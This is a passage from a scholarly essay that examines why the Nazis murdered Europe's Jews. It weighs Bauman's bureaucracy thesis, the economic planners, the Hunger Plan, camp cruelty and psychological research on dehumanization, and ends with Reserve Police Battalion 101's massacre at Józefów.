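Nearly two million of the victims were shot, many of them close to their homes. At Babyn Yar, a ravine in Kyiv, German units and their helpers shot 33,771 Jews in two days in September 1941, by their own count. Neighbours killed Jews too, as in July 1941, when Polish inhabitants of the small town of Jedwabne, encouraged by the Germans, burned hundreds alive in a barn. Joanna Tokarska-Bakir, a contributor to Palmer and Brzeziński's volume, argues that Bauman largely sidesteps Polish antisemitism and local participation. As Bauman would answer, the SS found shooting inefficient and bad for morale, and its search for methods that hid the victims from the killers led to gas, but the large shootings went on until late 1943.

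Bauman thinks the SS relied on discipline and distrusted zeal. Shaun Best, in *Agency and structure in Zygmunt Bauman's Modernity and the Holocaust*, objects that this account assumes rational organization stopped people from making moral judgments. Best thinks the Nazis had their own moral code, which praised self-control and encouraged people to overcome their feelings when they harmed outsiders.

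The evidence about senior officials favours Best. Michael Wildt's *An Uncompromising Generation* shows that most leaders of the Reich Security Main Office, which directed the murder of the Jews, were well educated, and that many had been radical nationalists since their student days. Bettina Stangneth's *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* documents that Eichmann told a circle of old Nazis in Argentina that he would have been satisfied only if Germany had killed all 10.3 million Jews on its lists. A few years later, at his 1961 trial in Jerusalem, he claimed that he had only followed orders.

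Most countries with a modern civil service have never tried to exterminate anyone, and the organizers of the Rwandan genocide killed at least as fast using village officials and machetes. Best objects that Bauman therefore can't explain why the Holocaust happened when and where it did. Bauman's theory still explains how thousands of people with no strong feelings about Jews could take part, though not why their leaders wanted the killing.

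### Economists and "surplus" people

In *Vordenker der Vernichtung* (1991, translated as *Architects of Annihilation*), the German historians Götz Aly and Susanne Heim studied the economists, demographers and agricultural experts who advised the German administration in occupied Poland. These experts considered the country overpopulated. In their view, too many people lived off too little land and ate most of what they grew, which left little to export or invest. Jews ran many of the small shops and workshops, and the experts believed that removing them would make trade more efficient and open places for Polish peasants. Aly and Heim concluded that the experts had helped to turn mass murder into a kind of development policy.

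Some officials reasoned like this. In 1941 economic advisers calculated what it would cost to feed the Warsaw ghetto and treated letting its inhabitants starve as one of the options. That July Rolf-Heinz Höppner, an SS officer in Poznań, warned Eichmann that there might not be enough food for all the region's Jews that winter. He asked whether it would be more humane to use some quick-acting agent to finish off those who couldn't work.

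The Germans had created this problem themselves by taking the Jews' property, cutting them off from their work and locking them in. Many of the economic managers drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures and wanted to put the ghettos to work. The historian Christopher Browning, replying to Aly and Heim, showed that these managers generally won the argument in 1940 and 1941. The SS then murdered the workers anyway. Gesine Gerhard adds in *Food and Genocide* (2009) that Aly and Heim admit they can't prove one of the claims in this part of their argument.

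The calculation also doesn't explain why Jews in particular had to be removed, since the experts considered millions of Polish peasants just as superfluous. A theory of overpopulation can give the number of people to remove, but the planners decided whom to remove first based on Nazi racial doctrine.

### The Hunger Plan

Food was a more serious problem for Germany, which imported about a tenth of its food in 1938–39, according to figures Gerhard cites. Its leaders remembered the hunger of the First World War and believed it had helped cause the collapse of 1918. Herbert Backe, the senior official in the food ministry, proposed to solve the problem by invading the Soviet Union and taking its grain.

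On 2 May 1941, seven weeks before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, senior officials from several ministries met to discuss the plan. The minutes, which Harvard's Nuremberg archive lists as *Memorandum on the economic consequences of the invasion of the Soviet Union* (1941), record their agreement that Germany could continue the war only if the whole army lived off Russian food from the third year of the war. They had "no doubt" that many millions of people would starve as a result. The English translation made for the Nuremberg trials understates the figure, which is *zig Millionen* (tens of millions) in the German text.

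Backe's guidelines of 23 May set out how this would work. Ukraine and the rest of the south grew more grain than they ate, and the forested north, including Moscow and Leningrad, depended on the surplus. The Germans would stop the surplus from going north and take it themselves. Backe's staff expected tens of millions of people in the north to become superfluous and to die or move to Siberia. Himmler used figures of 20 to 30 million, as did Hermann Göring, who ran the war economy.

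Of all the Nazi plans, this one came closest to following an instrumental logic. The need for food was real, and the deaths were a predicted result of taking it. Backe changed his mind about feeding Soviet people when they became useful. According to Gerhard, his wife noted in her diary in April 1942 that he thought Russian labourers could not work without normal rations.

Historians disagree about how far the starvation plan was a settled policy. Kay's *Exploitation, Resettlement, Mass Murder* (2006) describes a conscious policy of starvation, and in an article the same year he ranked the May 1941 meeting with the Wannsee conference of January 1942, where officials coordinated the murder of the Jews. Arnold and Lübbers (2007) reply in *The Meeting of the Staatssekretäre on 2 May 1941 and the Wehrmacht* that General Georg Thomas, the army's economic planner, had called the meeting mainly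 to settle staffing and organization, and that Backe used it to push his radical demands. Thomas had asked whether Germany should exploit the conquered economy or cannibalize it, and his office had generally preferred to keep factories running. Nobody in this debate denies that Backe made the plan or that Hitler wanted it.

The Germans never carried the plan out in full. The economic historian Adam Tooze, in the interview *The Nazi killing mentality*, says that Germany had too few troops behind the lines to starve 30 or 40 million people. Town dwellers walked to the countryside and traded for food, so the Germans could starve only people they had surrounded or locked up. An essay in The New York Review of Books puts the Soviet dead from this policy at four million. Most of them were prisoners of war or inhabitants of besieged Leningrad.

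The First World War is an unusually good comparison. Germany was under a tighter blockade then, hundreds of thousands of its civilians were dying, and in 1918 it occupied Ukraine specifically to get grain. German troops took the grain by force and shot peasants who resisted, but no ministry planned to starve Russia's cities. The situations also differed in that the 1918 occupation lasted less than a year and the planners of 1941 had the defeat of 1918 in mind. Still, the 1941 plan was far more murderous, even though German hunger had been worse in the first war. By then Germany had a government that ranked peoples by race. Backe told his officials in June 1941 that Russians had put up with hunger for centuries, that their stomachs could stretch, and that false pity was out of place.

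### Murdering workers during a labour shortage

By February 1942 about two million captured Soviet soldiers had died, mostly of hunger, cold and disease. With the war dragging on and Germany running out of workers, Hitler had approved the large-scale use of Soviet prisoners as labour in October 1941. Their death rate fell during 1942, though more than a million of them died later. The Nazis killed fewer of these men once they needed their labour, even though they despised them.

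During 1942 Germany brought in more than two million foreign workers, many of them by force, but it killed more Jews that year than in any other. Many of the dead were tailors, metalworkers and other craftsmen already working for the German army.

Officials pointed out the economic harm at the time. In November 1941 Hinrich Lohse, who governed the occupied Baltic states and part of Belarus, asked Berlin whether he was to kill all Jews regardless of economic interests, such as the army's need for skilled men in its workshops. The ministry replied in December that he should in principle ignore economic considerations. That same month Peter-Heinz Seraphim, an expert with the armaments inspectorate in Ukraine, reported to Thomas's office that the killings had removed much-needed craftsmen. He asked who was supposed to produce anything if Germany shot the Jews, let the prisoners die and starved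 the cities. Seraphim had written a long antisemitic study of Jews before the war, and Aly and Heim count him among the planners they describe.

In September 1942 General Curt von Gienanth, the army's commander in occupied Poland, protested that 100,000 of the Jews working there were skilled and that removing them would weaken the war effort. He lost his post within weeks. Himmler allowed some Jewish workers to live in camps under SS control, but wrote that one day they too would have to disappear, as Hitler wished.

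Economic interests only delayed the killing. Karl Jäger, who commanded a shooting unit in Lithuania, complained in his report of December 1941 that the army and the civil administration had stopped him from killing the last Jewish workers and their families. The Łódź ghetto, which made uniforms, survived until August 1944. At Auschwitz the SS picked out people fit for work and gassed the rest. But in November 1943 SS and police units shot about 42,000 Jewish labourers in camps around Lublin in two days. Himmler had a security reason for this, because prisoners at Treblinka and Sobibor had recently revolted, but they had revolted because the SS was exterminating them.

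The leaders did not misjudge the cost. The people responsible for production described it in writing, and their superiors told them to disregard it.

### Hungary and the islands

Historians often cite the deportation of Hungary's Jews as the most irrational act of the Holocaust. Germany occupied Hungary, its ally, in March 1944 because the Hungarian government was looking for a way out of the war. Between 15 May and 9 July, Eichmann's small staff and the Hungarian gendarmerie deported about 437,000 Jews, nearly all to Auschwitz, where the SS murdered most of them on arrival. During those weeks the Allies landed in Normandy and the Red Army destroyed a large part of the German front in Belarus.

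The deportations from Hungary took 147 trains over eight weeks, fewer than three a day, while the German railways ran many thousands, so the usual argument that the trains should have been carrying soldiers and supplies is weaker than it sounds. The deportations also supplied workers. Hitler had agreed in April to bring 100,000 Hungarian Jews to Germany to build underground aircraft factories, and the SS kept perhaps a quarter of the deportees for labour. Aly and the historian Christian Gerlach argue in *Das letzte Kapitel* (2002) that Hungary's government also used the stolen property to pay for the war and hold down inflation.

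There was plenty of greed in the Hungarian case. But the SS could have taken the labour and property without killing the people it gassed, who were mostly children, mothers and the old. Miklós Horthy, Hungary's head of state, halted the deportations in July under foreign pressure, and Eichmann then secretly deported another trainload of more than 1,000 people. Yet Eichmann had earlier offered, on Himmler's instructions, to trade a million Jews for 10,000 trucks. The offer may never have been serious, but the SS did let nearly 1,700 Jews leave for a ransom. Leaders who want to kill every member of a group may therefore still release a few for payment when they are desperate.

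Smaller deportations are harder to explain by any gain. In July 1944 German troops on Rhodes, at the far end of the Aegean, rounded up about 1,700 Jews, shipped them to the mainland on barges and sent them by train to Auschwitz. The journey took more than three weeks. The families had lived on the island for centuries, and the Germans were about to retreat from Greece. At Wannsee, Eichmann's list of Jews to be included in the "final solution" had totalled 11 million, including 200 in Albania and 4,000 in neutral Ireland.

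The killers also sought out infants. In August 1941, in the Ukrainian town of Bila Tserkva, an SS unit shot the Jewish adults and left about 90 children, none older than seven, in a building without food or water. Two army chaplains reported it, and a staff officer, Helmuth Groscurth, tried to stop the killing. The local German commander told him that the "brood" had to be killed. Field Marshal Walter von Reichenau gave his approval, and the children were shot. The Qianlong emperor usually spared Dzungar children and made them bondservants, and the Ottomans allowed Muslim families to take in some Armenian children. With few exceptions, the Nazis gave Jewish children no such chance to survive, because Nazi doctrine held that nobody could stop being a Jew.

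### Security against an imaginary enemy

The men who ordered these killings described them as self-defence. In January 1939 Hitler announced that if "international Jewry" plunged the nations into another world war, the result would be the annihilation of the Jewish race in Europe. Himmler met Hitler on 18 December 1941, a week after Germany declared war on the United States, and noted that the Jews were to be exterminated "as partisans". In October 1943 Himmler told party leaders in Posen that he had included the children because he did not think it right to kill the men and let their children grow up to take revenge on the next generation of Germans.

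Leader Maynard points out that even killing based on a fantasy as wild as the Jewish world conspiracy is still meant to serve an end, in this case protecting the state and the community from enemies who don't exist. Given that belief, much of the apparent waste disappears. Someone who thinks that Jews control Churchill, Roosevelt and Stalin will see killing Jews as part of the war, and will do it more urgently as the war gets worse. Defeats seemed to confirm the theory, so nothing that happened at the front could correct it.

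The conspiracy theory alone doesn't explain why the Nazis killed the Jews of Rhodes, though. Killing an island's shopkeepers would not have affected a cabal in London or Washington. The reasoning also requires the belief that every Jew, even a newborn, was dangerous by descent. The Nazis therefore needed a theory about what Jews were before they could treat them all as a security problem. By contrast, the Qing emperor drew an extreme conclusion from real wars and revolts.

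Germany's allies had joined the same war. Hungary, Bulgaria and Italy passed anti-Jewish laws, and Hungary and Bulgaria let the Germans take thousands of Jews from territory the two countries had occupied. But neither Italy nor Hungary handed over the Jews of its home territory before Germany occupied it, and Bulgaria refused to deport the Jews of its old territory. Their leaders were not humanitarians, and they also faced defeat, but they did not believe that their survival depended on killing every Jew. Romania was the exception. Its army and police killed several hundred thousand Jews, mainly in the east, but in 1942 it too refused to hand over those in its core provinces.

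The Holocaust fits the modest strategic account well enough. The ambitious account explains mass killing by the circumstances leaders face, and it does not fit because Jews posed no threat to the Nazi leadership.

### Cruelty

Much of what the Nazis did to Jews was cruel far beyond what killing required. Primo Levi, an Italian chemist who survived Auschwitz, described this cruelty in his essay "Useless Violence", in *The Drowned and the Saved* (1986). The SS sent people on journeys of several days without water or a latrine bucket. His own train carried dying women in their nineties, whom the guards could have left in their beds at the transit camp. Prisoners at Auschwitz had to lap up their soup like dogs because nobody gave them spoons, although the camp's storerooms held thousands of spoons from the victims' luggage.

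The American political scientist Daniel Goldhagen used such cruelty as his main evidence in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996). He argued that German culture had long held that Jews were evil and had to disappear somehow, and that the Nazis had only to give ordinary Germans permission to act on this belief. Obedience, peer pressure or careerism might explain why a man shoots on orders, he reasoned, but nobody ordered guards to set fire to old men's beards or make prisoners carry stones back and forth for no reason. He concluded that people do such things because they want to, and argued that Germans did them to Jews more than to others. He also described a death march from the Helmbrechts camp in April 1945, when guards kept starving and killing Jewish women although Himmler had forbidden it.

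Goldhagen was right that the killing needed an explanation beyond obedience. Leader Maynard reports that only a small minority of perpetrators in any modern mass killing seem to have acted reluctantly and on pain of death. But cruelty is not good evidence of a specifically German antisemitism. Lithuanian, Ukrainian and Romanian killers were often just as cruel to Jews, and Germans tortured Poles and Soviet prisoners. Croatia's fascist militia murdered Serbs so brutally that German officers complained. Cruelty also varied between individuals, and the murder of millions didn't depend on the sadists. Bauman quotes a study which concludes, from survivors' accounts, that most camps had one or at most a few SS men known for outbursts of sadism.

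Perpetrators can also be cruel for a purpose, most obviously to spread terror. That could explain the cruelty of Guatemala's army, which sometimes forced villagers to watch. It explains the death camps poorly, because the Nazis tried to keep them secret and the victims would not live to obey. Exhausting and humiliating people probably made them easier to control inside the camp, but this does not explain denying them water on the train, since a cup of water would not have caused a revolt.

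Levi found another purpose in the journalist Gitta Sereny's 1971 interview with Franz Stangl, the former commandant of Treblinka. When she asked why the guards had humiliated people they were going to kill anyway, Stangl answered that it conditioned the men who had to carry out the policy and made it possible for them to do what they did. Levi concluded that the killers degraded their victims so as to feel less guilty, and that this was the only use of what he called useless violence. If so, the killing produced some of the contempt, since a guard who already believed that Jews were vermin would not have needed to see them filthy and naked to be persuaded.

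In *Show Time*, the political scientist Lee Ann Fujii studies killings that the perpetrators staged in public: the murder of a prominent Tutsi family in Rwanda, the execution of Muslim men in a Serb-held village in Bosnia, and the lynching of a 22-year-old Black farm worker in Maryland in 1933. The Maryland mob took its victim from jail, hanged him and burned his body. He was already a prisoner, so neither killing him nor burning his body made the mob safer. Fujii argues that such displays were meant to affect neighbours and onlookers as well as to kill.

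*How to Do Things with Swords, or the Performativity of Violence* (2024), a review of the book in Oxford Political Review, criticizes Fujii for relying too heavily on the idea of theatre. Actors in a play already have their parts, but violence can also create new identities. If men become "Serbs" or "whites" in a new and harder sense by killing together, their hatred may result from the display as much as cause it.

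Research on American soldiers in Vietnam supports the idea that cruelty can bind a group. *Deviant Cohesion and Unauthorized Atrocities* (2024) examines soldiers who mutilated enemy corpses, which was remarkably common although the army explicitly prohibited it. The study finds that social dynamics within a soldier's unit explain who took part. Neither military advantage nor obedience can account for mutilating the dead against orders. Racial contempt may have made it easier, but that alone would not explain why some soldiers in the same army took part and others didn't.

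None of these purposes rules out hatred. With the same blow, a guard may enjoy hurting Jews, impress his comrades and quiet his own doubts, and he may not know which mattered most. Goldhagen therefore infers hatred from cruelty too quickly, but it is just as hasty to infer a dispassionate motive from a useful effect. Cruelty is mainly evidence about the people on the spot, who usually had some freedom over how they killed but little over whether the killing would happen. The pursuit of Jews to Rhodes is evidence about the leaders. It shows that they held beliefs about the danger Jews posed that no impartial observer could have held, but not how much they hated the people they deported.

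In May 1943 an SS court tried Max Täubner, an SS officer who had tortured Jews in Ukraine, had them shot without orders, and taken photographs. The judges decided not to punish him for the killings as such, since in their view the Jews had to be exterminated and none of the dead was any great loss. They accepted that he had acted out of genuine hatred of Jews and did not hold it against him. They sentenced him to ten years in prison, mainly because his cruelty was unworthy of a German officer and because he had shown the photographs to his wife and friends.

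## Dehumanization in propaganda and in experiments

The judges who sentenced Max Täubner accepted that he hated Jews, and they also thought his victims' lives were worthless. People call both attitudes dehumanization, but seeing no value in a person's life is different from hating that person. Psychologists have tried to separate the two in experiments. Their results matter here because someone who kills only to be safe might need indifference but not hatred.

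### The dehumanization hypothesis

In 1973 the social psychologist Herbert Kelman argued that people normally have moral inhibitions against killing, and that massacres become possible when these are weakened by orders from an authority, work broken up into routine tasks, and dehumanization, which deprives victims of an individual identity and of any connection with the killer. Two years later Albert Bandura and colleagues tested the effect of dehumanization in a laboratory. Students gave what they believed were real electric shocks, and they gave stronger ones to a group after hearing someone describe its members as rotten and animalistic. But the students presumably also liked that group less, and researchers still argue about whether dislike alone explains such results.

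In *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, Over (2019) reduces the hypothesis to two claims: that people see the victims of intergroup violence as similar to nonhuman things, and that this erodes their natural inhibitions against harming the victims, in extreme cases to the point of genocide and torture. This version of the hypothesis explains how people overcome their inhibitions against killing, but not why they want to kill.

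The philosopher David Livingstone Smith defended the idea most fully in *Less Than Human* (2011). He thinks people believe that every kind of creature has a hidden essence that makes it what it is, and that dehumanizers see their victims as human in appearance but subhuman in essence. Smith collected many examples from Nazi Germany and American slavery, and he calls dehumanization "a psychological lubricant for the machinery of violence".

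Most psychologists use "dehumanization" to mean something milder than what appears in propaganda. Lasana Harris and Susan Fiske define it as a failure to think about another person's mind. They found less activity in a brain region involved in thinking about minds when people looked at photographs of drug addicts and homeless people. Jacques-Philippe Leyens studied the tendency to credit outsiders with fewer complex emotions, such as remorse. Nick Haslam distinguishes denying people civility and reason, which likens them to animals, from denying them warmth and feeling, which likens them to machines. Evidence that people think less about a homeless person's mind does not show that the killers in Rwanda believed their neighbours were snakes.

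### Over's objections

Over, a psychologist at the University of York, doubts that animal comparisons reveal what people believe, because people also use them favorably. Richard I was "the Lionheart", and although Hutu propagandists called Tutsi snakes, American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on their own flag. She also doubts that laboratory evidence of white Americans associating Black Americans with apes shows that they believe the two are alike. A rat can learn to associate a grey square with food without ever trying to eat the square.

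Over also objects that propagandists constantly attribute human minds to their victims. In *The Jewish World Plague* (1939), the Nazi politician Hermann Esser called Jews weeds, parasites and worms, but he also called them swindlers, thieves and deceivers, which implies an ability to deceive that worms lack. Over thinks psychologists missed this because their lists of human traits are too flattering. When Haslam asked people what distinguishes humans from other species, they named traits such as refinement and moral sensibility. Over predicts that if he had asked what distinguishes humans from angels, they would have named greed and spite, which people readily attribute to their enemies.

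Over also questions whether seeing people as less than human leads to harming them. Parents don't think babies are refined or hold complex beliefs, but they love them, and Hitler loved his dogs. Killers often attack people for supposedly human failings such as treachery. They also humiliate victims and make them watch others die, which would be pointless if they saw the victims as rats.

Much of this last argument comes from the philosopher Kate Manne's 2016 article "Humanism: A Critique", in which she argued that recognizing people as human does much less to make us treat them decently than theorists suppose. Only a human can be a rival, a traitor or an ungrateful inferior. Her example is Elliot Rodger, who murdered six people in Isla Vista, California, in 2014 and said he was punishing women for preferring other men. He was enraged because women were capable of love and choice and had not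 chosen him.

Over explains animal insults as an efficient way to say several bad things at once. Calling people "lice" conveys that they are dangerous, as "enemy" does, but also that they are dirty, lowly and all the same. On this view, propaganda about vermin spreads fear and disgust without anyone having to believe that the victims are another species.

### The replies

Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, reply that Over attacks "an unrecognizable straw man". They treat humanness as a matter of degree, so a propagandist can call someone a thief and still consider that person less human than himself.

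Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2020), in *Commentary on Over (2020)*, make a similar complaint and propose that people may judge humanity the way they judge whether something is a bird, by how closely it resembles a typical one. A criminal is obviously human but can still strike people as a poor example of a human being. They also object to the argument, which Over takes from Manne, that calling someone a rat shows you know he isn't one. If calling people animals proves that the speaker sees them as human, no evidence could count in favour of dehumanization. But they concede that many theorists have simply assumed that seeing a human-like mind is enough to produce moral concern.

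Smith changed his theory to meet the objection. In *The Problem of Humanity and the Problem of Monstrosity*, he argues that dehumanizers see their victims as human and subhuman at once, and that this combination makes the victims seem monstrous to them. That would explain why the same pamphlet can describe Jews as both worms and schemers. But in *The Dehumanization Debate*, a review of Smith's book *On Inhumanity*, Traldi (2021) sees a new problem. Smith says that recognizing someone as human automatically triggers an inhibition against killing them, so if dehumanizers never stop recognizing their victims as human, the inhibition should remain. Smith allows that the inhibition can be "dampened down", so he could answer that seeing victims as both human and subhuman weakens it without removing it, but that claim would need evidence.

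In *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis*, Over (2020) answered her critics by asking what evidence would prove them wrong. She proposed that researchers count how often Nazi and Rwandan propaganda described victims as nonhuman and how often it described them in ways that fit only humans, instead of collecting examples of vermin. She also repeated that seeing victims as less than human is neither necessary nor sufficient for harming them. That is probably true, but dehumanization could still contribute to killing, just as smoking causes many cases of lung cancer without being necessary or sufficient for it. Over's argument is strong against the claim that mass killing requires dehumanization, but it does little to refute the claim that dehumanization makes killing easier.

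### Harming for money and harming as punishment

Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, suspected that dehumanization matters for only some kinds of violence. In instrumental violence, the perpetrator has no particular wish to hurt the victim but does so to get something else, while in moral violence he thinks the victim deserves it. The researchers defined dehumanization narrowly, as denying that someone can plan, feel pain or have emotions such as love and hatred, which kept it distinct from dislike.

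In their main experiment, the researchers asked 363 Americans to imagine that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. They told some participants that they would receive $2 million for it, and others that the man recruited poor young women into prostitution. They described him either as John, 29, brown-haired, ambitious and imaginative but also insecure, or only as "a man". Participants then rated their willingness from 1 to 7.

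| Reason for breaking the thumb | The stranger is John | The stranger is "a man" |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 3.90 | 4.64 |
| Punishment | 4.13 | 4.04 |

Leaving out the personal details made people more willing to hurt the man for money (p = 0.025) but made no clear difference when they were punishing him. Those two results alone don't show that the effect differed between the two situations, and the direct test of that difference gave p = 0.086, which is suggestive at best. FORRT's replication database entry, *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, lists one later replication attempt, published in 2024, and classes it as successful.

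The surveys in the same article show a similar pattern. In one, 101 people answered questions about American drone strikes. Respondents who credited innocent Iraqi civilians killed in the strikes with less of a mind approved of the strikes more (a correlation of −0.34). When the question concerned ISIS terrorists, there was no clear relation (0.11). In another survey, respondents who credited the victims with less of a mind approved more of sweatshops and animal experiments, but not of executing murderers or killing enemy soldiers.

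The researchers paid these respondents 25 cents to answer questions online, so the results don't measure what soldiers or ministers do. Still, they fit several of the historical cases. Like the respondents who thought about Iraqi civilians, the planners of SIOP-62 and the bombing of Germany mostly had another goal, and the deaths came with it. If dehumanization mainly makes this kind of harm easier, it is tied more closely to security logic than to hatred. Rai and colleagues suggest that Nazi comparisons of Jews to rats may have reduced the German public's sympathy more than they inflamed officials, which would have made it easier for the public to look away.

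This complicates the question of whether security logic can produce mass killing without dehumanization. Anyone who gives no weight to the lives of the people he kills is already close to dehumanizing them in this narrow sense. But he can get there without an ideology, through distance from the victims or a briefing that never describes them. Even these may be unnecessary, because people who had read about John's ambitions and insecurities still averaged 3.90 out of 7 when $2 million was at stake. The description had some effect, but the reward had a much larger one.

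The results on punishment fit Leader Maynard's view that accusing victims of guilt is a separate route to killing. Harris, who spoke of Germans reaping the whirlwind, and Bianchi, who claimed that Maya villagers "had sold out to subversion", both treated the victims as people who had made choices. Neither had to deny that the victims had minds in order to justify killing them. But nobody can sensibly blame an infant, and when perpetrators hunted down small children, they tended to speak of "seed", "brood" or future avengers. Such language treats danger as inherited, which is closer to Smith's idea of a bad essence than to punishment or indifference.

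### Nazi propaganda before and during the killing

Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, made a count close to the one Over had asked for. They took 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda published between November 1927 and April 1945, in English translation, and extracted the 57,011 words that referred to Jews. They then used a computer to count words from a dictionary of 326 mental terms, some about experience, the capacity to feel ("hurt", "enjoy"), and others about agency, the capacity to think and act on purpose ("plan", "think"). They compared the months before July 1941, when the Germans began murdering Jews indiscriminately in the occupied Soviet Union, with the months from then on.

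Before July 1941, the share of experience words in passages about Jews declined (p = 0.032), while the share of agency words stayed about the same. Experience words became more common over those years in passages from the same propaganda that did not refer to Jews, so the decline seems specific to Jews. It also came before the mass murder, as Kelman's theory predicts. The share of negative emotional words about Jews showed no trend, so growing hostility doesn't easily explain the decline.

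After the killing began, propaganda about Jews used more words that attributed agency to them, such as "plans", "evil", "sadistic" and "guilty", and more words about threats. Landry and colleagues call this demonization, because the propaganda now portrayed Jews as clever and purposeful but morally subhuman. This portrayal resembles Smith's monsters, though Over could equally say that the propagandists were describing human enemies. The change in wording does seem to rule out the idea that the Nazis thought of Jews as mindless while they were murdering them.

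The rise in agency words is weak evidence that the portrayal of Jews changed, because it was almost as large in the passages that did not mention Jews (0.45 against 0.47 on the same scale). Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and propaganda during such a large war probably contains more talk of plans and intentions whatever its subject. The change in particular words, such as "guilty", is better evidence.

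The data are also limited. Only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyse, and 81% of the months before July 1941 were missing. One person selected the passages, and the effects were small. Counting words can't distinguish a sentence about Jews suffering from one about Jews making Germans suffer. The paper calls its results suggestive, which is fair.

### Is dehumanization just dislike?

The largest recent study favours the dehumanization hypothesis. Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, combined earlier studies with a total of 128,022 participants. Most of the studies asked people how human or how "evolved" a group was, often by having them place it on the picture of an ape gradually becoming an upright man. Support for violence had a correlation of 0.35 with dehumanization and 0.16 with dislike. When they put both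 into one model, dehumanization still predicted support for violence (a standardized coefficient of 0.30) and dislike did not (0.04).

Most of those studies had measured dislike only as cold feelings, which is a weak measure of hatred. The team therefore surveyed another 3,773 Americans, Russians, Ukrainians, Israelis, Palestinians, and Indian Hindus and Muslims, and also asked about anger, disgust, hatred, and whether the other group was immoral or stupid. Dehumanization predicted support for extreme violence in all seven samples, with coefficients from 0.14 among Hindus to 0.40 among Ukrainians. The team then asked people who had rated the other group at 70 or below on a 100-point scale of humanness whether they meant this literally. Of the 1,180 people analysed, 59% said they literally believed the group was less than human in some sense, and the rest said they were expressing some other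 attitude. Over's suggestion that such language is mostly metaphor looks too strong for people living through a war.

These findings seem to contradict Rai's. The Americans in the 2025 study rated Islamist terrorists, Russian soldiers and paedophiles, whom they presumably thought deserved punishment, and dehumanization still predicted support for killing them. In the earlier research too, the link was strongest for wartime enemies and people who had broken moral rules.

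The most likely reason for the conflict is that the two teams measured different things. A respondent may place a child abuser near the apes to condemn his character, while knowing that he can plan and feel pain. *'It's not just immoral!'* (2025) supports this reading, since participants rated people as less evolved the more harmful or degrading their acts were. If so, the ape scale partly measures moral condemnation, even though Landry's team tried to control for that statistically. The studies reviewed in *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization in Children's Evaluation* (2026) also support this reading, since different measures of dehumanization correlate only moderately, and sometimes not at all.

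Newer experiments on subtler forms of dehumanization support Over's position. Earlier work had found that people wanted harsher punishments for criminals to whom they attributed fewer human traits. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (2024) reports six preregistered studies that reproduced this result and then tested whether it arose because the listed traits were mostly desirable. Attributing undesirable traits to criminals predicted the punishments, but denying them human traits as such did not.

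Nearly all of this research measures what people say they support. Landry and colleagues ran an experiment on 753 Americans, using a method already known to reduce dehumanization, and concluded that dehumanization can promote support for violence. But expressing support for violence in a survey is very different from ordering a massacre, and leaders rarely take part in such surveys.

### Contempt that follows the killing

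Contempt can also result from violence. Rai's team found a small version of this when they asked 352 people to imagine a stranger, and some of them to imagine pricking his finger with a pin for $10. Those who imagined hurting him for money rated him as having less of a mind than those who did not (3.91 against 4.46 on a five-point scale). People who imagined pricking an evil stranger as punishment rated him as having slightly more of one. When the stranger was asleep, imagining the punishment clearly raised his rating, from 2.98 to 3.60, as though people wanted him to understand what was happening.

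The sociologist Aliza Luft, who has studied Rwanda and the Holocaust, thinks the same thing happens in genocides. *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?* (2025) cites her argument that dehumanizing talk may justify killing that has already begun, reinforce the new norms around it and ease the killers' guilt. McDoom's finding that much of the radicalization in Rwanda came after the killing started fits her account, as does the timing of the Qing inscription that called the Dzungars demons.

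Johannes Lang, who writes about violence in the Nazi camps, goes further and doubts that dehumanization explains much of that violence. He thinks guards enjoyed power over prisoners because the prisoners were people who could feel humiliated. Stangl's explanation of the humiliations at Treblinka fits this view less well, since it implies that the guards needed help to stop seeing the prisoners as people.

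If contempt can follow the killing, it is hard to tell from interviews what killers believed beforehand. Some of the killers whom the journalist Jean Hatzfeld interviewed after the Rwandan genocide said they had not regarded their victims as human. They may have held this view before they started killing or come to it after weeks of killing. Like the prisoners Straus interviewed, they had a motive to excuse themselves.

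## The men who did the shooting, and what machines change

Historians have asked how much ideology the men who do the killing need, as opposed to the leaders who order it. They have studied this question most closely in Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 men, because prosecutors questioned 210 of its former members in the 1960s and early 1970s.

### Józefów, 13 July 1942

In *One Day in Jozefow*, Browning (1991) describes the men as an unpromising group from which to recruit murderers. Most were dock workers, truck drivers, salesmen and clerks from Hamburg, too old for front-line service, and their average age was 39. They had grown up before the Nazis took power, and about a quarter of the rank and file belonged to the party. Few had ever been in combat.

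In July 1942 the battalion received orders to clear about 1,800 Jews from Józefów, a village in occupied Poland. The railway line to the Sobibor death camp was down, so the SS could not deport them there. The policemen were to send the young men to a work camp and shoot everyone else, about 1,500 women, children and old people.

Major Wilhelm Trapp, the commander, explained the task at dawn with tears in his eyes. He said he disliked the orders but that they came from above, and he reminded the men that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany. According to two witnesses, he also said that the village's Jews had supported the partisans. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. When one man stepped forward, his captain began to berate him, but Trapp told the captain to be quiet. Ten or twelve others followed. Goldhagen, in *Hitler's Willing Executioners*,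 thinks the offer was probably open to everyone, since one witness remembered younger men stepping out too.

The battalion's doctor drew the outline of a body on the ground to show the men where to aim. In the forest, each policeman walked beside one victim to a clearing, made the person lie face down, and fired into the neck at point-blank range. Goldhagen estimates that each shooter killed between five and ten people. By midday someone had brought alcohol for the shooters. Some men asked to stop, and their sergeants usually let them. Others lingered near the trucks or missed on purpose. Most continued until dusk, and that night they ate almost nothing and drank heavily.

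Browning estimates that 10% to 20% of the battalion avoided killing. These men were mostly left alone, though some got extra guard duty and no promotion. Heinz Buchmann, a reserve lieutenant who ran his family's lumber business, refused to take part in shooting unarmed women and children. Trapp protected Buchmann, who was promoted after returning to Hamburg.

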